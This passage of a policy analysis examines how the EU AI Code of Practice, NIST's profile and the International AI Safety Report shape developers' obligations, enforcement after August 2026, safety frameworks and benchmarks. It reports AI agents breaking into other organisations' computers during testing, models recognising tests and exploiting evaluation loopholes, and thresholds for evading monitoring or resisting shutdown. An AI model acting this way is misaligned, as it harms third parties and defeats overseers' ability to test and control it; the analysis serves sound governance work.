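Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The UN panel uses the same term and cites them for it. This is uptake in the strict sense, with both a citation and distinctive wording, although Bengio's role in both the report and the panel makes it less surprising. The panel also cites the report's 2026 edition on the weakness of safety testing and the misuse of open models, but it does not adopt the report's three groups of risks.

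Government texts have used the report in different ways, none of which creates a duty:

- **NIST** borrowed the interim edition's three groups as an optional way to arrange its twelve risks.
- **The drafters of the EU Code** checked their mandatory list against the interim edition, among other international frameworks. This is the closest the report has come to influencing a rule, but the drafters don't say which risks it affected.
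- **Australia's industry department** has a web page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. The department names the Australian on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The page makes the findings easier to find and asks nothing of Australian companies.

### An indirect route into EU law

The report could have more legal weight through a company's own risk assessment. Signatories of the EU Code have to gather outside evidence and run state-of-the-art evaluations. A scientific review is an obvious place to learn what that involves, even if they have no specific duty to read this one.

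For example, the International AI Safety Report says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Suppose a signatory tests a new model for hacking skills, gets a low score, and never checks whether the model recognised the test. The AI Office could point to the report and ask why the company had ignored a well-known problem. The report would be evidence of what a competent developer should have known, but the company's duty would still come from the Act and its commitment from the Code.

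Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the report's 2026 edition, and all four companies have signed the Code. They would find it hard to claim that they didn't know what the report says.

The route has weak points, though. A company can choose other sources, and a general finding about AI models may not apply to its own models. It could answer the AI Office with better evidence, or with a different review whose conclusion suits it better. The report also describes what developers already do, while the Code calls for evaluations that go beyond accepted best practice, so a company that only copied the report's methods might fall short.

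A company could also use the report to justify doing less. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. If, in late 2026, a signatory quoted the report's statement on loss of control to justify a low risk estimate, it would leave out the Hugging Face incident. Signatories have to consider incidents when they look for risks, so the AI Office would have good grounds to object.

The narrowing makes this route much more useful for some risks than for others. All four of the Code's specified risks have at least a partial counterpart in the 2026 edition, although its section on weapons covers only biological and chemical ones. Discrimination and privacy have no counterpart, and outside evidence could matter most for these risks because a signatory can still decide that they aren't systemic. A company looking for a reason to stop considering them might cite their absence as a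 sign that experts don't see them as frontier risks. That would be a poor argument, since the report omits them partly to avoid duplicating other people's work.

The AI Act's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's, could strengthen the connection by passing on a finding from Bengio and colleagues or from the UN panel's work on bias. A signatory would then have to consider that finding, whereas now it can choose a different source.

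## When a listed risk becomes an obligation

The AI Act already required companies to assess systemic risks, so it isn't obvious that the EU Code's list of risks added to their obligations. A signatory that ignores the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks could face a large fine, but the fine would be for breaching the Act. The NIST profile and the International AI Safety Report list the same risk, but neither obliges companies to address it.

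### Four tests

A listed risk amounts to an obligation if it passes four tests:

1. A named party must do something about the risk.
2. The party would not have to do it if the risk were not on the list.
3. Breaking the rule has a legal consequence.
4. Somebody has the power to enforce it.

The second test is the hardest to apply. A list of risks might describe obligations without creating any, just as a leaflet about taxes doesn't create taxes, even if it is the only thing most taxpayers read.

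Neither the NIST profile nor the International AI Safety Report creates obligations by itself. NIST leaves every action in its profile optional, so the profile's twelve risks fail the first test. Texas law offers a defence to companies that follow the profile but doesn't require them to follow it. The International AI Safety Report contains no requests or instructions to companies. A contract or a court could still give either document some force, but the duty would then come from the contract or the judgment.

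The Code passes the first test because its signatories commit to assessing four specified risks. Whether it passes the other tests depends on how it relates to the Act.

### What signing the Code does in law

Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. A signatory can therefore show the Commission what it did under the Code as evidence that it assessed and mitigated systemic risks. Article 56 sets out what codes should cover and allows the AI Office to invite providers to adhere to them, but doesn't make them binding.

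Some writers wrongly call this a "presumption of conformity", a term from EU product law meaning that authorities must assume a product complies until somebody shows otherwise. Article 55(2) settles the matter, because it grants that presumption only to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, and only for the duties the standard covers. The Code also states in its first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", but that sentence alone wouldn't rule out a presumption, since a company's opponents can rebut one.

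The difference would matter in a dispute. Suppose a signatory follows every measure in the Code and concludes that its chatbot poses no systemic risk to mental health, but is badly wrong. If the company were presumed to comply, it could wait for the Commission to prove a breach. Without that presumption, it can offer its work under the Code as evidence, but the Commission can decide that the evidence isn't good enough.

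The difference is smaller in everyday supervision. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they follow the Code. It also promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods will get.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives false or incomplete answers to a formal request, refuses to take measures the Commission has asked for, or denies it access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The power dates from 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Breaking a commitment in the Code is not one of the grounds for a fine, and a signatory that skips a measure can still argue that it met Article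 55 in another way.

The Code does affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount. Presumably this mainly helps companies that kept their commitments.

### Signatories, a partial signatory and a refusal

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance with Article 55 | How they show compliance with Article 53 |
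|---|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | The Code | The Code |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | The Code | Other means |
| Refused to sign | Meta | Other means | Other means |

The European Commission says that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties in that chapter. xAI therefore has to show in its own way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules, but it has made the same commitments as OpenAI on the four specified risks.

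The list applies to fewer companies than signed the code. Few companies have a model in the systemic-risk class, so the safety chapter probably imposes no obligations yet on many of the 21 signatories. Meta's refusal to sign matters more than a single company's absence normally would, because Meta is one of the few companies that can afford to train models large enough to fall in that class.

### One model, two harms

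A hypothetical company releases a new model in the EU in December 2026. The model is in the systemic-risk class and handles text and images. It is very good at finding flaws in software, and it readily turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. All three documents mention both risks.

| Source | Cyberattacks | Non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, if the company has signed | Must assess the risk | Must consider the risk, and assess it only if it seems systemic |
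| AI Act, if the company hasn't signed | Must assess the risk if it is systemic, by its own adequate method | The same, with more room to argue that the risk isn't systemic |
| The Act's new ban | Not covered | Must not offer a system that generates the images |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Advised to test for offensive capabilities | Advised to prevent the system from generating the images |
| International AI Safety Report | Reads about the evidence | Reads about the evidence |

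A signatory has to put cyberattacks through the whole assessment process for specified systemic risks. A company that hasn't signed has to work out for itself first whether the risk is systemic.

The Code lists the images only among its further examples. Weaker models can make them about as well, so a signatory could consider the risk, decide that it isn't systemic and do nothing more. It would then have kept its commitments on this risk even though its model still produced the images.

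Another part of EU law now deals with the problem more directly. In the summer of 2026, legislators amended the Act and banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news service Yicai. Banned practices carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

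So the harm with the weaker position in the Code has the stricter rule in the Act. The ban prohibits anyone from offering a particular kind of system, and it has a penalty and an enforcer. The images were in the NIST profile from July 2024 and among the Code's examples from December 2024, but neither entry prohibited anything. The ban doesn't depend on any of the three lists, and legislators could have passed it without any taxonomy of AI risks.

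The ban leaves a gap for companies that supply only the model. It covers AI systems, and the European Commission explains that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. If our company offers the model through its own app, it has to comply. If it only licenses the model to other companies, the ban probably applies first to those that build the apps, and our company may have no firm duty beyond considering the risk under the Code.

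The Act's transparency rules also require providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake. Labels help when someone fakes a politician's speech, but they do little for a person whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her.

### Did the Code's list change anyone's obligations?

The case that it did goes as follows:

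1. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't name any.
2. The Act's definition is vague enough for a provider to argue that a particular risk isn't systemic.
3. The Code takes that argument away from signatories for four risks.
4. The Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code.
5. A signatory that leaves out one of the four is therefore much more likely to face enforcement than it would be without the list.
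6. So the list changed what signatories have to do.

The first and third premises follow from the texts. The fourth depends on the Commission's stated policy, which it could change. The second is true of some risks but much less true of others.

Someone with the opposite view could argue that the Code's list adds nothing to anyone's legal duties. If cyber offence meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, Article 55 already required providers to assess it. Otherwise, the Code can't create that duty, because a code of practice can't amend a law. They could add that signing the Code is voluntary, and that Article 101 has no penalty for breaking the promises a company makes by signing.

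This seems correct as a statement of the law, and it means that, strictly speaking, the list fails the second test. But it assumes that someone already knows which risks meet the definition. Until the Commission or a court decides, a company has to interpret a few abstract phrases itself, and it will be tempted to choose the interpretation that involves less work. A duty to drive at a safe speed changes in practice once the police announce that they consider 50 km/h safe on a particular road, even though the law stays the same. The Commission made a similar announcement when it accepted the Code as adequate.

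The list's effect on obligations depends on the risk. It probably made little difference for CBRN weapons and cyber offence, because Recital 110 already mentions both and a leading developer would have little credibility if it claimed that its best model's hacking abilities were irrelevant to systemic risk.

Loss of control was easier to dispute. NIST had left it out in 2024, and the International AI Safety Report still stated in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. A provider could have cited both and argued that it had nothing to assess. Harmful manipulation is also easy to dispute, because a model's effect on a whole population is so hard to measure. Signatories to the Code have to assess both risks anyway, so its list made the most difference for the two risks that a reluctant company could most plausibly have left out.

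In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that relatively little of the Act deals with malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect models. This finding concerns how much work the Code requires once a risk is listed. They also warn that codes and standards leave providers a lot of discretion, which could weaken the limits on AI agents.

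### Companies outside the Code

The list may also affect companies that haven't signed. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, a non-signatory like Meta can choose its own methods but is still expected to cover the listed risks. It would have to explain to the Office why it hadn't assessed harmful manipulation, for example.

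This goes further than the Act, under which non-signatories need adequate means of complying with Article 55, not with the Code. Mätzler is also one lawyer interpreting one round of letters, and his firm represents AI providers. His reading is still plausible, because officials who have accepted one document as adequate will naturally compare others with it, and the AI Office pointed out during the drafting that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider.

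For companies that haven't signed the Code, the list is closer to a strong hint than a duty, because they can still argue before the Commission, and later in court, that one of the four risks isn't systemic in the case of their model. A signatory would find this harder, since it would have to explain why it had promised to assess the risk.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The Code's drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list, arguing that other parts of the AI Act and other laws would deal with it better. The most relevant rules, the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

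The amendments moved the start of the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council of the EU gave them final approval on 29 June 2026 (Gardhouse et al.). Until December 2027, a signatory can decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, while a recruitment firm that uses its model has no high-risk duties under the Act, only duties under EU discrimination law.

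The delay also affects the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems will have to carry out before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

National governments were behind schedule even before the postponement. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

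The amendments didn't postpone the duties in Article 55, but the European Commission says the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Enforcement therefore already covers the hacking skills of a model released in September 2025, but not yet those of a model released in July 2025.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), tell a provider to take corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The AI Office does most of this work. It has opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a tool for whistleblowers.

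The Commission began using these powers within weeks:

- **24 August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler.
- **26 August:** Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.
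- **1 September:** Virkkunen wrote that the EU was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, as reported in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).
- **11 September:** A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.
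- **9 October:** The Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by their AI agents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).
- **14 October:** The two cases became known as the Act's first enforcement test through Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts.
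- **November:** The Commission asked both companies for more. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

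As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding or a fine under these powers. A request for information is the mildest step available. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

The record weakly supports the idea that the Code's list directs enforcement. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern loss of control and cyberattacks, two of the four specified risks, and the August questions about theft, outside evaluators and monitoring resemble the Code's measures. None of the reported questions is about discrimination or intimate images. But the agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which would have interested any regulator even without the list.

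### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The outcome of the two cases may depend on whether the Act covers internal testing, which no list of risks can settle. Both incidents happened while the companies were testing models, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority, but Bloomberg's sources say they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

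Under the same article, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world, but OpenAI hadn't meant to test it there, so a court could reasonably decide either way on whether this was testing in real-world conditions.

The Code is clearer on this point. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and Samwald and colleagues expressly include development before release. If the lawyers are right about the Act, a signatory that failed to assess the risk of loss of control during testing would have broken its commitment, but the Commission couldn't fine it for that. The list would have changed the company's promises but not its legal obligations, and it would fail the third test as well as the second.

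### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

The fourth test asks only whether somebody has the power to enforce a rule. Using that power takes staff, expertise and information. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. (Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.)

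In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to use every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about things such as computing power and evaluation results.

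That would matter a great deal for the four specified risks. An official doesn't need technical knowledge to notice that a company has left cyber offence out of its report. It is much harder to tell that a company has included it but run a weak test, and the AI Office may have to test the model itself to find out.

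## What developers tested before and after

Leading AI companies were testing whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks before the EU Code committed anyone to it. The biggest change since then concerns harmful manipulation. Of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025, only OpenAI and Nvidia tracked it, and OpenAI dropped it a month later. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all included it in a framework. The Code is probably one reason, but a California law took effect in the same period, and OpenAI has published no risk tiers for manipulation.

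### Company practice before the Code

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy that sets out which severe risks it tests its best models for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. By March 2025 there were twelve published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

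Lily Stelling and other researchers compared documents of this kind with the Code's third draft. For most of the draft's safety measures, they found that at least five companies had already described something similar.

A precedent is much weaker than compliance, though. A company that writes that it "may" invite outside testers has set a precedent for independent evaluation, but the Code normally requires that evaluation. When five companies have set a precedent, the others still have not. A company can also publish a policy and not follow it.

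A later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments rather than how safe the companies are, and the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry.

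Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. Their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence. If companies rarely look for unlisted risks, the choice of which risks to list matters a great deal.

### The frameworks, risk by risk

METR updated its comparison in December 2025, five months after the final Code. The table compares the two versions on the Code's four specified risks. "Both" means the company's framework covered the risk in March and in December.

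| Company | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both | Added | Both, but only as automated AI research | Neither |
| OpenAI | Both, but only biological and chemical by December | Both | Both, as model autonomy and later AI self-improvement | Dropped |
| Google DeepMind | Both | Both | Both, as deceptive alignment and later misalignment | Added |
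| Meta | Both, but only biological and chemical | Both | Neither | Neither |
| xAI | Both | Both | Both | Neither |

Most of the entries didn't change, and at least one change came before the Code. The Future of Life Institute dates the Anthropic framework in the December comparison to 14 May 2025, so the company had added cyberattacks about two months before the Code was final.

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to whether it changed its framework. Meta refused to sign, and the revised framework it published on 14 July 2025 covers the same two risks as before. xAI signed the safety chapter, but its August 2025 framework doesn't cover manipulation either. Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole Code and hadn't added manipulation by December. Mistral AI, another signatory, isn't among METR's twelve companies, so it has no comparable before-and-after record.

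Signatories send the AI Office a fuller version of their framework than they have to publish, so the lack of a heading for a risk in these public documents is only weak evidence that a company ignores it. Amazon, for example, could be testing for manipulation and reporting the results in confidence.

Critics of the third draft suspected that the drafters had fitted the mandatory list to what companies already did. The March comparison is consistent with this for CBRN, which eleven of the twelve frameworks covered in some form, and for cyberattacks, which ten covered if Cohere's entry on malware counts. It fits poorly for manipulation, since only OpenAI and Nvidia covered persuasion. Just as many companies, Nvidia and Cohere, covered unlawful discrimination, yet the drafters kept manipulation on the mandatory list and took discrimination off it in the same month. Existing practice therefore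 can't explain why they treated the two differently.

### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking manipulation risk and later started again. Its early framework had a category for persuasion. On 15 April 2025, five weeks after the Code's third draft listed harmful manipulation as a mandatory category, OpenAI adopted a new framework that dropped the persuasion category. The new framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It left long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks for further research (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, its public safety report covered the three tracked categories.

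OpenAI brought back manipulation as a risk category in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal requirements. OpenAI names the Code as one of the rules it is following and uses the Code's four risk categories. It also copied some of the Code's wording, including "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use" in its definition of cyber offence. OpenAI had already accepted the phrase "operational use" in the White House commitments of July 2023.

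The list changed what OpenAI writes about, but it is much less clear that it changed what OpenAI tests before a release. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI's framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and none for manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the first three risks and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing models beforehand.

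This argument is partly right, because a laboratory test can't reproduce a whole influence operation. But monitoring catches a campaign only after it has begun, and a company can at least measure beforehand how persuasive its model is. The published framework is a summary, so the version the AI Office receives may include more about manipulation.

Google DeepMind went further and, on 22 September 2025, announced a new threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025)). The company told reporters that its tests for the threshold included human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated on 17 April 2026, still labels the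 threshold exploratory.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, is for meeting legal requirements. According to a summary Anthropic updated in July 2026, the compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, among other risks, and includes a system of tiers for evaluating models. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not manipulation or cyberattacks.

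Anthropic's voluntary policy omits manipulation, which suggests that the company included the risk in the other document because a rule required it, not purely on its own judgement. But Anthropic also studies cybersecurity and election integrity outside both documents, so it may well have done some of the same testing anyway.

Adding a risk to a framework doesn't determine how strictly a company will judge it. Under its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind considers the added risk from its own model likely to be low if another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. Three months later, the AI Office told signatories to use this kind of marginal-risk reasoning only in exceptional circumstances.

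### California's law and other explanations

The main rival explanation is California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

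SB 53 explains the timing of Anthropic's compliance framework very well. Anthropic published the framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law's deadline, and presented it as a response to the law. The company had signed the EU Code months earlier without publishing anything similar.

California's SB 53 is a weaker explanation for the inclusion of manipulation than the Code. In its framework, which has to satisfy both, OpenAI describes severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Biological weapons and major cyberattacks fit that description easily, but a campaign to sway an election could do great damage without killing anyone or destroying any property. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that recent rules on frontier AI largely agree on methods such as risk assessment and transparency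 but disagree on what to govern. Most likely, companies published compliance frameworks because of California's law and included manipulation in them because of the Code.

That account doesn't fit Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, commends the company for not writing a separate compliance document. Flynn and colleagues credit the company's own research on manipulation, discussions with outside experts and evolving best practice, but don't mention the Code. The final Code was ten weeks old at the time, which left very little time to develop a new set of tests. But manipulation had been in every draft since November 2024, so Google could have started preparing long before.

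Google's wording is some evidence that the Code influenced the company. Google calls the risk "harmful manipulation", as the Code does, whereas OpenAI had called it persuasion. Flynn and colleagues write of models that interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, and the Code's definition of loss of control uses the same three verbs in the same order. In the 2026 version, Google looks for risks by considering its models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", which are the Code's three kinds of risk source. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but three from a company that had signed the Code probably aren't.

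A before-and-after comparison can rule out some explanations. For example, the Code can't have caused companies to start testing for biological weapons, because they were already doing it. The comparison can also show when a risk entered a framework and whether the wording matches. But it can't separate the effects of two laws that applied to the same companies within months of each other, or show what a company would have done without either.

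Testing before the Code can't be cleanly separated from testing after it, because drafts were public for eight months and companies commented on them throughout. Companies also influenced the Code, since its drafters deliberately built on safety frameworks that companies already had. A better comparison would check whether tests for manipulation appear earlier or more often in the Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office than in the records of companies that didn't sign. Outsiders can't do this, because most of those reports are confidential.

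### Do popular benchmarks test for the Code's risks?

Companies often report their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues examined how many of these questions related to the Code. They reviewed technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, then chose five of them and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

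There were too many questions to classify by hand, so the team had a language model decide which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code each one tested, if any. The final Code has 14 capabilities and ten propensities. To check this method, human experts first classified a sample of 597 questions. The team compared three models with the experts and picked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with them most. Its agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

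On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested a tendency to hallucinate, 31.2% tested unreliable performance and 17.2% tested discriminatory bias. A question could count towards more than one category. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The team also counted the questions related to each of the four specified risks. The Code doesn't assign capabilities and propensities to particular risks, so the team had to do this itself. The last column counts only the questions that test the most directly relevant abilities.

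| Risk | Questions the team linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading. Most of it comes from questions about hallucination and bias, and most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU. Any wrong answer to these counts as a hallucination, although getting an exam question wrong isn't evidence of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Similarly, most of the questions linked to loss of control are about misalignment, and these are largely exam questions on ethical theories.

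### How far to trust the result

The AI judge classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. This looks like an error, because the benchmark consists of very hard academic questions, and it's difficult to see how a problem in mathematics or ancient languages could reveal harmful tendencies. The judge also found exactly the same number of hallucination questions in the benchmark, which makes an error more likely. Prandi and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the benchmark is ahead of its time.

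The validation has a gap too. If no benchmark contains questions on evading oversight, the sample of 597 probably didn't contain any either, so the good agreement scores don't show whether the judge would recognise one. The zeros are still believable, because most of these benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, and testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer requires letting it operate a computer.

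The larger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. The team left out tests of coding skill, and its six benchmarks don't include SecureBio, a biology benchmark that its own survey shows both OpenAI and Anthropic used. It also left out companies' private tests and confidential work by outside evaluators. Several frameworks already included automated AI research in March 2025, and Magic's and OpenAI's included autonomous replication. So the study shows that the best-known public benchmarks provide almost no information about three of the Code's four risks and little about the fourth, but not that companies weren't testing for those risks.

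It is still useful to the AI Office as a warning that a company could fill a report with tens of thousands of test questions and leave out nearly everything relevant to loss of control.

### Specialised tests and what has changed since

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, looked at specialised tests instead. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, commissioned the study, which doesn't represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren worked from the third draft of the Code and found that the state of testing varied greatly between the four risks:

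- **Cyber offence:** quite mature, with tests of hacking skills and of models' willingness to misuse tools. Meta, which didn't sign the Code, produces one of the main collections.
- **CBRN:** several efforts under way, mostly on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** at an early stage. In one test from OpenAI, an AI tries to talk another AI into sending it money.
- **Loss of control:** also at an early stage. The main example is METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete on their own with 50% reliability.

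The example tests for the last two risks measure them only indirectly. Persuading a chatbot to hand over money may take quite different skills from persuading a voter, and a model that can work alone for hours won't necessarily resist its operators. A low score on tests like these would therefore be a poor reason to call a risk acceptable.

Vanschoren recommends testing in two stages to save money. All general-purpose models would get a fairly cheap check of their capabilities, with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only the more capable models, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would get expensive tests for particular risks. This is sensible for hacking and biology, but less convincing for manipulation and loss of control, because the quick check would rely on the least developed kinds of test.

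In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a new study of manipulation with human participants. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assigned them to a group without AI or to one of two groups with AI. In one of the AI groups, the model had explicit instructions to steer participants. The researchers then measured attitudes again and tested whether behaviour had also changed. The study measured both how readily the model tried to manipulate people and how effective it was. This is much closer to the harm in the Code's definition than a conversation between two chatbots.

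Companies have also set thresholds for evading oversight, one of the abilities that none of the six benchmarks tested. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings to undermine human control. The GovAI post calls this definition notably vague and says it isn't clear which tests would determine whether a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control includes the ability to evade monitoring of a model's written reasoning. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

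In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) still recommend two of the six older benchmarks, MMLU for knowledge and TruthfulQA for factual accuracy. For AI agents, they add measures of what the agent does. An agent that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does on other safety tests, and one that too often acts without asking for confirmation can't score well on human oversight. They map their framework to EU rules but haven't yet validated it in real deployments.
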